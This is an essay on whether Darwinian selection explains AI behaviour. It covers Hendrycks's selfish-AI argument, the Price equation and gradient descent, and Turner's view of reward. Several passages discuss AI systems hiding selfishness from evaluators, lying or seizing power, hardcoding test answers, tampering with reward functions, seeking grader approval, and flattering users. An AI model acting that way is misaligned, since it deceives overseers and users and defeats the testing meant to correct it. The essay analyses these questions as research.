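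Yudkowsky granted that incompetent companies go bankrupt, but he compared this to short-lived stars disappearing from the night sky. We see more of the long-lived stars, yet new stars don't inherit their longevity. He concluded that people design nearly all the complicated features of a firm. If three-quarters of new firms fail, survival selects one candidate in four, which is two bits by his measure of optimization, whereas one page of a staff manual contains thousands of bits.

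This objection works better against treating firms as parents than against treating routines as genes. A restaurant chain can open its five-hundredth branch from the same manual as its first. A commenter under the post added that companies copy each other's successful ideas without reproducing. Another replied that they do so less than people suppose, since few American manufacturers adopted statistical quality control even after its advocates had promoted it for half a century. So a growing company can copy its own routines faithfully even if other firms in its industry copy them poorly. Selection among firms can make a useful routine more common, but it rarely explains where a complicated one came from. Nelson and Winter didn't rely on selection to explain the origin of routines, because the firms in their model look for better ones when profits fall.

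### The end of the *Journal of Memetics*

Dawkins introduced the word "meme" in 1976 for a unit of culture that spreads by imitation, such as a tune or a slogan. Supporters of memetics, the proposed science of memes, argued that a meme could spread even if it harmed the people who carried it, and many of them explained religion this way. According to *Why Did Memetics Fail?* (Chvaja, 2020), the *Journal of Memetics* ran from 1997 to 2005, published 41 original studies and closed because it received too few good submissions.

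Bruce Edmonds, one of its editors, had warned in *Three Challenges for the Survival of Memetics* (2002) that the field would be "selected out" unless it soon became more than a conceptual framework. *Memetics is Dead but What's the Study of Cultural Evolution Otherwise About?* (2015) quotes the diagnosis he gave in the final issue. Evolutionary models of culture were doing well under other names, he wrote, and only the close analogy between memes and genes had failed. People can describe a thing as a replicator even if it doesn't have a replicator's properties in any significant sense. Memeticists had also tried to explain religion and consciousness before they had evidence or detailed causal models. Tyler, a defender of memetics, disputed the citation data that Edmonds used to show its decline, but the shortage of papers is also evidence of that decline.

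Chvaja compares memetics with gene-culture coevolution, a theory that began in the same decade and also applied Darwin's ideas to culture. Researchers working on that theory did not assume that culture comes in discrete units. They modelled when learning from others is beneficial and tested hypotheses drawn from the models. Memeticists argued over whether memes exist inside people's heads or outside them. The third test, successful prediction of surprising facts, is decisive here. In 2019 Susan Blackmore, one of the last prominent memeticists, was still asking whether any testable prediction could distinguish memetics from ordinary theories of cultural evolution.

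Memes may also have less heredity than they seem to. Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues (2021) argue in *Culture without copying or selection* that a tradition can last because people keep changing it in the same direction. Suppose many people hear different rambling versions of a story, and each retells it without the parts that are hard to remember. The versions will become more alike, although nobody copied accurately and no version drove out another. A stable tradition is therefore weak evidence of accurate copying. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014) say in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* that models based on selection have led to substantial progress but leave out how people reconstruct what they learn.

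We can always define "Darwinian" broadly enough to include culture, so *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* concludes that we should ask how useful the label is rather than whether it applies.

### Hendrycks's argument about selfish AI

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies Lewontin's conditions to AI. Dan Hendrycks works at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

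1. AI systems will vary, new ones will resemble earlier ones, and some will spread more than others.
2. So natural selection will act on AI systems, and competition may make it stronger than their developers' safety measures.
3. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and the circumstances in which it produces altruism are unlikely to apply to AI.
4. So the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

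The first step is easy to accept because companies adapt models to different jobs, and developers reuse designs and data even when they train a new model from scratch. Hendrycks requires only some similarity between one version and the next. But populations with very little capacity to adapt also meet this minimal definition.

For the second step, Hendrycks compares an agent that never breaks the law with one told only not to get caught. The less restricted agent has more options, so it does better whenever breaking the law undetected would help, and careless companies will gain on careful ones by using it. Owners will also find it easier to switch off a self-contained system than one built into their daily operations. He also notes that developers replaced programs whose rules people could inspect, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, with neural networks that perform better but are harder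 to understand.

Animals sometimes help others even when doing so harms them, mainly when the others are relatives or partners who may return the favour. Hendrycks doubts that this would protect people from AI, because we aren't its relatives and a system better than us at everything would gain little from our help.

The third step depends on what "selfish" means. Hendrycks uses the word for behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. An AI that takes over someone's job will often count. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also counts AI systems that help people develop more intelligent but less interpretable ones. Selection unsurprisingly favours selfishness defined this broadly, since almost any product that displaces human work would qualify. Hendrycks fears that AI systems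 will lie or seize power, but the conclusion doesn't imply this without separate evidence that such behaviour helps a system to spread.

One of his own examples is evidence against his argument. Microsoft prevented users from removing its browser, Internet Explorer, which gave it the kind of advantage he expects self-preserving AI to have. The browser still lost to Chrome because it was slow and failed on many websites.

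### Wolves and dogs

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions. Dogs also meet them, since dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and breeders decide which animals reproduce. People often kill dogs that attack humans, or stop them from breeding, and many breeds have become meek and obedient as a result. Lewontin's conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. Biologists seldom need to distinguish natural from artificial selection, as both Godfrey-Smith and Hendrycks observe, but anyone predicting an animal's temperament does need to.

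Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of changing definitions partway through, because he shows that AI systems will undergo selection in the minimal sense, then predicts traits typical of blind selection in the wild. The fourth test settles this case, because we know of a difference that makes the inference fail. Nobody controls reproduction in the wild, whereas developers decide which AI models to train, release and withdraw. Developers also borrow ideas from rival models and replace whole designs at once, which makes AI even less like a paradigm Darwinian population.

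A domesticated system can still be dangerous. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill. A competitive market also has no single breeder. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power became safer despite competition, because of regulation and, for airlines, because passengers avoid companies with a bad record. They concede that AI has far more uses than a reactor and that its makers understand it less well. They add that breeders didn't understand genetics either, but this example is not very reassuring, since some of the potatoes those breeders produced were poisonous.

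Two episodes at OpenAI show how selection works on models already in use. In April 2025 the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered people too much. The users who tried it before release had seemed to like it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, so many users protested that the company quickly restored the old model for paying customers and kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026. People made every decision, as Boudry and Friederich would expect. But users' preferences favoured a trait that the developer didn't want, and their attachment kept a model in service for months. Hendrycks had predicted that merely appearing useful could help a system to spread.

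A capable AI might also hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. Boudry and Friederich reply that this objection assumes the selfishness that natural selection was supposed to explain. That is a fair reply to the claim that selection gradually creates selfishness. But if training produced a few selfish systems for some other reason, testing could remove the ones that showed their selfishness and leave the ones that hid it.

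A commenter on *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* made the related point that Yudkowsky's requirements apply to the evolution of complex structures, whereas a single copying error that disabled a machine's off switch could be disastrous without any further evolution. Hendrycks's argument could likewise hold without many generations of accumulated change if a harmful variant already existed and only had to spread.

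Whether a harmful trait spreads among AI systems depends on the size of its advantage and how often developers remove the systems that have it. Suppose one system in a thousand has a trait that makes it spread 10% faster than the others in each generation. If nobody intervenes, systems with the trait will make up half the total after about 73 generations. If developers find and withdraw one in ten of them each generation, their number relative to the rest is multiplied by 1.1 × 0.9, or 0.99, each generation, so they slowly disappear. If developers find and withdraw only one in twenty, the factor is 1.045, and these systems still reach half the total, but take about twice as long.

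Hendrycks expects people to do less and less of this checking as companies hand over decisions to AI, including how to build the next generation. Boudry and Friederich think such systems would plan their own development, so selection would still not be blind. That may be true, but people would no longer be the breeders, so they could take little comfort from the comparison with dogs. Both sides would expect AI systems to develop the traits Hendrycks describes if the systems copied themselves without human supervision and competed for money and computing power.

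## Whether natural selection and gradient descent are one process

Hendrycks and his critics argued about selection among AI systems that had already been trained. Other writers make the stronger claim that training is itself a kind of natural selection because the two processes follow the same mathematics. If they do, findings about evolution might apply to neural networks as directly as findings about a spring's oscillation apply to an oscillating circuit.

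### The Price equation

The usual starting point is an equation that the population geneticist George Price published in 1970. It splits any change in a population's average into two parts. Write qᵢ for the share of the population that belongs to type i, and zᵢ for that type's trait value. In the next generation, let q′ᵢ be the share descended from type i and z′ᵢ the average trait of those descendants. The average changes by

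Δz̄ = Σ q′ᵢz′ᵢ − Σ qᵢzᵢ.

Adding and subtracting Σ q′ᵢzᵢ gives

Δz̄ = Σ (q′ᵢ − qᵢ)zᵢ + Σ q′ᵢ(z′ᵢ − zᵢ).

The first sum is the change that occurs because some types leave more descendants than others. The second is the change that occurs because descendants differ from their parents. If we define relative fitness as wᵢ = q′ᵢ/qᵢ, which always averages 1, the first sum equals the covariance of fitness with the trait, and the equation takes its usual form:

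Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz).

Suppose half of a population has a trait value of 1 and the other half has a value of 3. Individuals of the first type leave one offspring each, those of the second leave three, and all offspring are exactly like their parents. The second type then makes up three-quarters of the next generation, so the average rises from 2 to 2.5. The average number of offspring is 2, so relative fitness is 0.5 for the first type and 1.5 for the second. The covariance is the average product of the two deviations from the mean:

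½ × (0.5 − 1)(1 − 2) + ½ × (1.5 − 1)(3 − 2) = 0.5,

which accounts for the whole change. If every offspring had come out 0.2 below its parent, the second term would have been −0.2 and the new average 2.3.

The equation holds whatever caused the difference in offspring. The covariance would still be 0.5 if the trait had no effect on survival and lightning had happened to kill most of the first type's young. The equation also works outside biology. In *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation*, the evolutionary biologist Frank (2017) applies it to the ways people travel. Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and rate driving at 4, while half take the train and rate it at 6. A year later, 70% take the train, and roadworks have cut the rating for driving to 3. The average rating has risen from 5 to 5.1, because the switch to trains added 0.4 and the roadworks took away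 0.3.

### Frank's formula

Eight years later Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, used the equation to bring natural selection and the main training algorithms under one formula:

Δθ = M f + b + ξ.

Here θ is the list of a network's parameters or a population's average traits. The force f measures how steeply performance rises with each parameter or trait, and the metric M sets how far a given force moves them. The bias b covers changes that the current force doesn't cause, and ξ is random noise.

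The first term comes from the covariance in the Price equation. If we plot fitness against the trait and draw the best-fitting line, its slope is Cov(w, z) divided by the variance of the trait, so the covariance equals the variance times the slope. In the example with traits 1 and 3, the variance is 1 and the slope is 0.5, so the covariance is again 0.5. With several traits, M is the table of their variances and covariances. If every beetle in a population has legs of the same length, the variance in leg length is zero and selection can't change it, however useful longer legs would be.

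As a population becomes narrower, the slope of the fitted line approaches the gradient at a single point. Frank then drops the population and lets a programmer choose the metric, M. Gradient descent and Newton's method use the same force and differ only in this metric. Suppose a program is minimizing the error 2(x − 5)² and starts at x = 1, where the error falls at a rate of 16 per unit of x. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 moves x by 0.1 × 16, to 2.6. Newton's method divides by the function's curvature, which is 4, and moves x by 16/4, to the best value of 5.

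Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, estimates the gradient from a small random batch of the training data, which adds noise. Adam, perhaps the most widely used training algorithm, also keeps running averages of the gradient g and of its square:

m = u × (old m) + (1 − u) × g, and v = s × (old v) + (1 − s) × g².

It then moves each parameter by a step proportional to m/√v. The old value of m acts as momentum, so the parameters can keep moving for a while after the gradient falls to zero.

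| Process | Force | Metric | Bias | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | slope of fitness on traits | variation in the population | changes between parent and offspring | chance |
| Newton's method | gradient | inverse of the curvature | none | none |
| SGD | gradient | a step size | none | sampling of the data |
| Adam | gradient | a step size, smaller where recent gradients were large | momentum | sampling of the data |

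### What an identity can predict

Frank writes that his law is "not an empirical hypothesis but rather a universal mathematical structure", and elsewhere calls it simply a notational partition of change. This matters for anyone arguing from evolution to AI, because every possible process fits the formula. Even a program that added 1 to every parameter regardless of performance would fit it, as pure bias, and so would one that changed parameters at random, as pure noise.

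The equation for the spring and the circuit rules out most of the ways a mass could move, so we learn something about a system when we find that it obeys the equation. The Price equation is more like the rule that a bank balance changes by deposits minus withdrawals. That rule is true of every account and helps people see where their money went, but nobody can work out next month's balance from it alone.

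The Price equation doesn't imply that evolution improves anything. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) asks whether fitness must rise over time in a population of AI systems that design their successors. If the trait in the equation is fitness itself, the covariance term becomes the variance in fitness, which can't be negative. But the second term can be negative, and the paper concludes that a rise is guaranteed only at very low mutation rates. In the example with one and three offspring, selection raises average fertility from 2 to 2.5, but if mutations reduce each descendant's fertility by 0.6 on average, the average falls to 1.9. Predicting whether fertility will rise or fall therefore requires measuring the effect of mutations.

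The same goes for the force. A biologist who calculates fitness from how many offspring animals had is only describing what happened. If she works out from their anatomy how much having longer legs should help them escape, she can predict the next generation's average leg length, and may be wrong. Frank draws this distinction himself, and values his formula for showing how fields with different vocabularies are related. He also derives some results that hold only under certain conditions. For example, if the penalty for a step grows with the square of its length, and the metric M defines length, the best direction for a small step is M f. This helps explain why engineers and biologists keep arriving at similar expressions, but we can't conclude from it that a particular network will behave like a species.

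### Sourbut's proof

The AI researcher Oliver Sourbut started from a definite model of selection and proved that it climbs a gradient. In his model, a parent leaves one exact copy and one mutant, and the fitter of the two is more likely to become the next parent. He made six assumptions:

- Each genome has a fixed fitness score, whatever other genomes are around.
- A genome is a list of continuous numbers, and the list never gets longer or shorter.
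- Mutations are equally likely in every direction.
- Mutations are vanishingly small.
- The population is never larger than two.
- Individuals don't exchange genes.

The proof relies on symmetry. Each uphill mutation is as likely as its opposite, but the uphill mutant wins more often. Sideways movements cancel out, so the average step points straight up the gradient. Suppose fitness rises by 1 for each unit east and doesn't change from north to south. Mutants appear 0.1 units away, equally often in each of the four directions, and a mutant's chance of winning is ½ plus half its fitness advantage. Eastern mutants win 55% of the time, western ones 45%, and the others 50%. The average step is ¼ × 0.1 × (0.55 − 0.45), or 0.0025 units due east.

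Sourbut described selection of this kind as mathematically equivalent to SGD, though he stressed that none of his assumptions fully holds for real evolution. He also sketched a version for larger populations whose members mix their genes.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist replied that the two processes have different noise. In SGD, the noise comes from the choice of training examples. If some examples push two parameters up and the rest push both down, so that the pushes cancel over the whole data set, SGD will always move the two parameters together. In Sourbut's model, a mutant with one parameter up and the other down is just as likely to win as a mutant with both up, so the two move independently.

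Step sizes differ too. Gradient descent takes longer steps where the slope is steeper. Sourbut required only that a larger fitness advantage never reduce a mutant's chance of winning, so his assumptions allow the fitter individual to win every time. In that case, the average step is as long on a gentle slope as on a steep one.

nostalgebraist also thought that the gradient was bound to appear. The model treats all directions alike except for the slope of the fitness function, and vanishingly small mutations can't detect anything about the function beyond its slope, so the average step had no other direction to take. By that standard, almost any optimizer that doesn't calculate curvature would count as gradient descent.

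Sourbut answered that random changes in the environment could give selection correlated noise as well, and that Adam and other standard variants also alter their step sizes. He doubted that such details affected the conclusions people wanted to draw. nostalgebraist countered that engineers keep inventing variants because the details matter, and that nobody can call a detail unimportant before saying what the conclusion is. Sourbut later accepted that using "SGD" without qualification might mislead, and placed his models in the broader class of noisy gradient methods.

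nostalgebraist was right about the word "equivalent", since two equivalent processes should share their noise. But Sourbut's result is more than a new name for an analogy, because it fixes the average direction of change and lists the conditions under which it does so.

### *Direct From Darwin*

If selection and training share their mathematics, the connection should produce something that neither field already had. *Direct From Darwin* (Grimmer, 2026) is a good test of this because it derives training algorithms from a model of an evolving population. Grimmer calls Frank's formula "taxonomic rather than generative" because it sorts an algorithm into parts without identifying a kind of reproduction or mortality that would produce them, and because it leaves the noise unexplained.

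Grimmer assumes an asexual population in which a genotype's fitness doesn't depend on who else is present, and in which mutation adds the same variance μ² in every direction. He then follows a small group within that population. If the group has variance V, selection moves its average genotype by V times the gradient of the logarithm of fitness, so V acts as the step size. Mutation meanwhile widens the group to V + μ². The calculation is accurate only for narrow groups, so each generation he picks a smaller group at random from within the old one. The random choice shifts the average, and the variance W of that shift has to satisfy

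W = μ² − (V_next − V).

For example, if μ² is 0.0001 and the step size falls from 0.0100 to 0.0095, then W is 0.0001 + 0.0005 = 0.0006. Since W can't be negative, the step size can't rise by more than 0.0001 in a generation.

SGD and many approximations of Newton's method satisfy this condition if a programmer adds the right noise. Adam doesn't, because its momentum keeps the parameters moving when the gradient is zero, whereas an asexual population without differences in fitness can change only by chance. Grimmer therefore replaces the momentum with extra variance along the direction of past progress, which speeds up selection only if the current gradient has some component in that direction. His conclusion about Adam depends on his assumptions, however, and Sourbut has suggested that mate choice and migration could give evolution a kind of momentum.

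Grimmer ran one experiment, on a standard test called the Rosenbrock function. Its best point lies at the end of a narrow, curving ridge, with height

−(2 − x)² − 100(y − x²)².

At the point (−2, 4), the curvature across this ridge is about 3,400, roughly 29,000 times the curvature along it. Plain gradient ascent needed a step size of 0.000003 to avoid overshooting. The mutation variance was 0.0001, so random mutations outweighed the effect of selection and the population wandered. Adam with added noise and the repaired version of Adam both handled the ridge.

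The experiment shows that Adam still works with the repair on a problem with two parameters, but this is little evidence that the repaired algorithm would train a large network well. The repaired algorithm multiplies Adam's momentum by a factor that equals 1 when the two algorithms agree. It averaged 0.91 but had a standard deviation of 28, so individual steps often differed greatly from Adam's. Grimmer describes his main contribution as interpretive and doesn't claim to have invented a better optimizer.

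Grimmer's more interesting result is a proof that two accounts of evolution describe the same process in asexual populations. Ronald Fisher thought that selection moves large populations predictably, while Sewall Wright thought that small groups had to drift at random to cross the level ground between fitness peaks. Grimmer imagines a maze with corridors of equal fitness, deadly walls and an exit to higher fitness. Any single line of descent finds the exit by drifting, but the whole population spreads along the corridors and reaches it at a predictable time.

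The proof also limits what we can infer from the match with Newton's method. The modeller chooses the groups, and Grimmer says there is no reason to expect a real population to take on the variances that an advanced optimizer uses. If someone shows that a fast algorithm faithfully simulates evolution, then some possible lineage takes that path, but a typical species may climb more slowly.

### Features of evolution that the proofs leave out

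Sourbut and Grimmer both assume that an organism's fitness doesn't depend on which others are around, but in side-blotched lizards it does. Orange-throated males take territory from blue-throated ones, yellow-throated males sneak past the orange ones to mate, and blue-throated males guard their mates well enough to keep the yellow ones out. Each colour spreads when the colour it beats is common, so the most common colour changes in a repeating cycle. A process that always increases a fixed function can't cycle like this, because the function's value would have to rise at every step and still return to where it started.

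The Price equation still holds for the lizards in every generation, which again shows how little it rules out. Some machine learning also lacks a fixed objective. When developers train one network to produce fake images and another to detect them, the training can go in cycles. Anyone using these proofs therefore has to check for a fixed objective in machine learning as well as in nature.

Evolution also splits populations into species. If birds on an island divide into a long-beaked and a short-beaked species, there may be no bird with the average beak, and an equation for the average no longer describes any of them. Ordinary training adjusts a single network, which can't split. Sourbut's version with gene mixing assumes that no new species form. nostalgebraist expected a population spread over the possible settings of a large network to break up quickly and to look like many separate runs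 of gradient descent.

A third difference is that nothing in nature stores a formula for fitness, whereas a training program usually contains its objective. This may matter less than it seems, because two programs that make the same updates produce the same results whether or not they store the objective. For example, a program can find 1/√x by repeatedly replacing a guess y with y(1.5 − xy²/2). For x = 4, a guess of 0.4 becomes 0.472, then 0.498, and approaches 0.5, although the program never calculates an error. Storing the objective does make it easier for people to read and change.

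### What carries over

The second test, whether a proof or a mechanism explains the property in question, determines which conclusions we can transfer. The Price equation holds for every changing average, so it can't support a conclusion about training in particular. The other proofs support conclusions that follow from taking small, noisy steps up a fixed slope. For instance, both selection and gradient descent can get stuck on a low peak if every small change makes things worse.

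Learning within a lifetime is a better example. Frank describes a simplified version of a simulation by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan, in which each genotype is a string of 20 bits and only one string succeeds. A random string has about a one in a million chance of matching it, and a near miss scores no better than a complete failure, so selection can't favour strings that are closer to the target. Hinton and Nowlan then let each individual try out random changes during its life, without passing them on. Suppose each try flips each bit with a probability of 10%. A string with one wrong bit now succeeds on 1.4% of tries and a string with two wrong bits on 0.15%, so selection favours the closer string. Programmers use the same arrangement without a population when they train a network briefly on a task, discard what it learned, and adjust its starting parameters so that the next brief training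 will go better. The explanation applies to both cases because it depends on learning making closer starting points more successful, however the starting point is chosen.

Conclusions that depend on noise need more checking. *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, by Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, describes how batch noise helps SGD find solutions that work for the whole data set. Grimmer reports that the paper proves that one class of evolutionary algorithms approaches SGD in a limit. It also compares SGD's "flat minima", where small changes to the parameters hardly affect the error, with an effect that biologists call the survival of the flattest. For example, one organism might have a fitness of 10 but mutants that all die, while another has a fitness of 8 and so do its mutants. If 10% of offspring are mutants, the first has an effective fitness of 9 and outcompetes the second.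 At 30%, its effective fitness is only 7 and it loses. The comparison is promising because random changes penalise fragile solutions in both fields, but batch noise can be much stronger in some directions than others, and a network may be fragile in a direction where there is little noise.

We can't infer gradient descent's speed from evolution's. In a network with a million parameters, only about a thousandth of a typical random mutation's length lies along the gradient, and almost all of the movement is sideways. Gradient descent calculates the slope for every parameter at once. Two processes can therefore move in the same average direction but need vastly different numbers of steps. These proofs also don't involve goals, so they don't establish whether a trained system will pursue the objective that its training rewarded.

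## Being selected for a goal and having that goal

Biologists write that swallows migrate because they want to escape the cold, and AI researchers write that a model wants low loss, meaning low error on its training data. This shorthand is usually harmless, but some arguments about AI depend on the difference between a system that training selected for producing a result and a system that pursues that result. Evolution is the most common example in these arguments.

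### Purposes of animals and purposes of evolution

Biologists explain animals' behaviour by goals even when the animals couldn't have those goals in mind. Worker honeybees eat eggs that other workers have laid, and a biologist may say that they want the colony to rear the queen's offspring instead. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, points out that a bee's nervous system is too simple for it to literally want this. The biologist is explaining why egg-eating evolved, by describing its function as if it were the bee's goal.

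The philosopher Samir Okasha thinks this way of talking is worth keeping because it attributes a goal to the whole animal, whereas a function belongs only to a single trait. Treating the bee as an agent therefore implies that its traits evolved because they contribute to one overall goal, its fitness. Okasha calls this condition unity of purpose, and some animals don't fully meet it.

In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry an X chromosome whose genes destroy all the sperm that carry a Y. Suppose losing so many sperm reduces a male's offspring from 100 to 80. An ordinary X would reach about 50 of the 100, because the rest inherit the Y, but the sperm-killing X reaches all 80, so it can spread even though the fly has fewer young. The fly's mating behaviour still serves its reproduction, so no single goal explains both how it mates and how it makes sperm. Similarly, some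 of an animal's behaviour can serve a parasite. A liver fluke makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass every evening and clamp itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it, allowing the fluke to complete its life cycle.

Wilson, reviewing Okasha's 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, objects that we call people agents even though they have conflicting motives. In some flowering plants, mitochondrial genes spread by making the plant male-sterile. Okasha says we can't treat sterility as the plant's goal, but Wilson replies that we could say the plant tolerates it. If unity comes in degrees, a little conflict can't rule out treating something as an agent. That seems right, but assuming that everything in the fly serves the fly would still lead to mistakes about its sperm.

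Okasha is much more wary of treating natural selection itself as an agent, as people do when they say that evolution wants us to reproduce. Speaking this way would be reasonable if selection reliably made populations fitter.

### Does selection maximize fitness?

In the simplest models of natural selection, where one gene affects survival, mating is random and each genotype's fitness never changes, a population's average fitness rises until it reaches a peak. Birch's *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* describes how this result fails when biologists relax the assumptions. With two genes, average fitness can fall, because mating breaks up combinations of genes, and a gene that helped a parent may harm a child who inherits it alongside different genes.

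Average fitness can also fall when each individual's fitness depends on its neighbours. Suppose a share p of the trees in a forest grow tall, and the number of seeds each tree leaves is

4 − 2p for a tall tree, and 3 − 2p for a short one.

Tall trees get more light, so they always leave one more seed than short trees and eventually take over. But the average number of seeds per tree is 3 − p, where p is the fraction of trees that are tall, so it falls from 3 to 2 as they spread. *How frequency-dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue* credits Sewall Wright with recognizing that selection can lower the average in this way.

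Each tree in the tall forest does maximize fitness in a weaker sense, because it does the best it can given the others. A tree that stayed short would leave 1 seed instead of 2. Ecologists who treat animals as agents usually need only this weaker sense, but even it has exceptions. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects people against malaria, while two copies cause a serious disease. A population can't consist entirely of people with one copy, because on average half of their children would inherit either two copies or none.

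*The purpose of adaptation* argues more generally that Ronald Fisher's "fundamental theorem of natural selection" shows why organisms look as if their purpose were to maximize fitness, even if they don't fully succeed. On a modern interpretation, the theorem is exactly true but covers only part of the change in average fitness. If half the trees are tall and we treat the seed numbers as growth rates, the spread of tall trees raises the average at a rate of 0.25, while the extra shade lowers it at a rate of 0.5. The theorem covers only the 0.25, and the shade is treated as a worsening environment. Okasha's chapter *Wright's Adaptive Landscape, Fisher's Fundamental Theorem* concludes that the theorem doesn't give selection an intrinsic tendency to produce adaptation. To tell whether selection produces adaptation in a given case, we need evidence about the particular trait.

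### "The model wants low loss"

People speak in both ways about AI too. Saying that gradient descent is trying to reduce loss treats the training process as an agent. This is less misleading than the equivalent statement about evolution, because a training program does contain a formula for loss.

The claim that the model wants low loss is about the product of training, and it has much less support. The training program calculates a language model's loss by comparing the model's predictions with the word that came next in a text. When a customer later uses the model, there is no such word, and nothing calculates the loss. The network contains whatever reduced loss during training, much as bees have the habits that helped their ancestors' genes to spread. Those parts of the network have a function, but this doesn't imply that the network has a goal.

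Okasha describes a test for goals in animals from the psychologist Anthony Dickinson, who studied rats that press a lever for food. After a rat has learned to press the lever, the experimenter uses conditioning to make the food unattractive. If the rat then stops pressing, the food was probably its goal, but if it keeps pressing, it was acting from habit.

### Turner on reward

The same question arises about models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a training program scores a model's actions and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score is called the reward, and many people have assumed that a sufficiently intelligent model will want it. In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, argued against this in *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner was mainly discussing methods with an update rule such as

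change in parameters = step size × reward × gradient of log π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the network takes action a in situation s. The rule makes a rewarded action more likely. The reward is a number in the training program, and the network doesn't need to represent it at all.

Suppose someone rewards a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is processing information about rubbish and bins when it gets the reward, so the reward strengthens the computations that led from seeing rubbish to picking it up. Later the robot may work out that the reward comes from a button. Turner sees no reason for it to want to press the button, since nothing has yet trained it to act for the sake of reward. Pressing the button would also teach it to care about buttons, which would interfere with collecting rubbish. Turner thinks people avoid directly stimulating their own reward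 circuits for a similar reason, because doing so would make them stop caring about other things they have come to care about, such as their dogs.

One reply is that training selects for high reward, so it should select systems that aim at reward. Turner answered that the same argument would predict that evolution, which selected for genetic fitness, produced animals that aim at genetic fitness, and it didn't. Training that selects for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot is rewarded for reaching a target, and the target is the only red object in every training room, training selects just as strongly for seeking red objects.

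Critics raised two better objections. The first was that a network trained by a simple rule might still learn to plan internally, and it could plan for reward. The second was to Turner's argument that reward-seeking would have to start early in training, before a system had a concept of reward. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. In a later post, Turner withdrew this argument and rated reward-seeking as more likely than before, but still predicted that ordinary training would not produce it spontaneously.

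Selection for a goal isn't enough to show that a model has that goal. According to *Physics of RL*, reinforcement learning always favours reward-seeking, but reward-seeking may never develop, even in an endless training run. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* lists other motives that can do equally well under selection. For instance, a model that wants influence after its release has a reason to behave in whatever way gets it selected.

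### Testing whether a model seeks reward

Models often cheat on coding tasks, for example by writing the answers that the tests expect directly into their code. Researchers call this reward hacking, and some readers took it to refute Turner. Turner replied that a model can exploit a badly written test without caring about the reward signal. In an experiment that Turner cites, Anthropic gradually led its model Claude towards rewriting its own reward function, and Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This is good evidence that Claude rarely tampers with its reward, but weaker evidence about its motives, because a model could choose its answers to please the grader without changing the grading code.

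Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, used a test rather like Dickinson's. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy read that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in the Python language, while the model's developer prefers ordinary for-loops. The other copy read the reverse. The researchers then measured

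grader gap = comprehension rate of the first copy − comprehension rate of the second.

If the first copy used comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed its developer would have a negative gap. Having two authorities with opposite preferences matters because a model that had read only about the grader might assume that everyone likes comprehensions and use them for that reason.

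The grader gap tended to grow across successive versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The gaps stayed near zero when the researchers set other authorities against each other, such as the user and the developer. In another model, gpt-oss-120b, the grader gap rose from 33 points to 86 when Redwood Research trained it to reward hack. The late version of o3 also changed how honest it was depending on what it believed the grader rewarded.

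These results count against a strong reading of Turner's claim, since the models' behaviour depended on what they believed would earn reward, and more so after more training. But the results don't show that the models meet Turner's own definition of a reward optimizer, which is a model that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. Højmark and colleagues also don't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for some other purpose, such as avoiding modification. Turner was right that we can't infer a desire for reward from the fact that training uses reward, but that desire, or something close to it, can still develop.

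### The argument from contraception

Yudkowsky and Soares draw a more alarming conclusion from the same fact about evolution in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* describes how they use it against the idea that we can get friendly AI by repeatedly selecting models that respond in a friendly way. The argument runs roughly as follows:

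1. Evolution selected our ancestors for how well they reproduced.
2. People nevertheless don't want as many descendants as possible, and many use contraception.
3. Training selects AI systems in a similar way.
4. So trained AI systems will have goals that their developers didn't intend.

In *The evolution argument sucks*, the objection to the first premise is that evolution isn't a person and has no goals, so people who use contraception aren't defying anyone. The post also gives the natural answer, which is to treat evolution as a loss function, a score that determines what survives without anyone having to want it to be low. Birch's cases complicate this, because selection doesn't always improve a fixed score, but contraception lowers a person's number of children however we define fitness.

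Quintin Pope objects to the step from evolution to human desires. Evolution shaped adult minds only indirectly, through genes that set up the brain's learning rules and reward circuits, and people acquire most of their particular desires by learning over a lifetime. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, while the brain has something like 100 trillion connections, so genes can't specify each connection. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts every parameter of a network directly. Pope therefore compares AI training to learning within a lifetime, and evolution to the choice of a training method.

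One of the usual examples is the human taste for sugar and fat. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares explained that this taste once led people to eat healthily and now leads them to eat Oreos. But the brain's reward circuits respond to sugar, and people who eat Oreos have learned to like what those circuits reward, so learning within the lifetime worked. The mismatch was between the circuits and health, which is more like a developer choosing a proxy that fails in new conditions than a model failing to learn what it was rewarded for.

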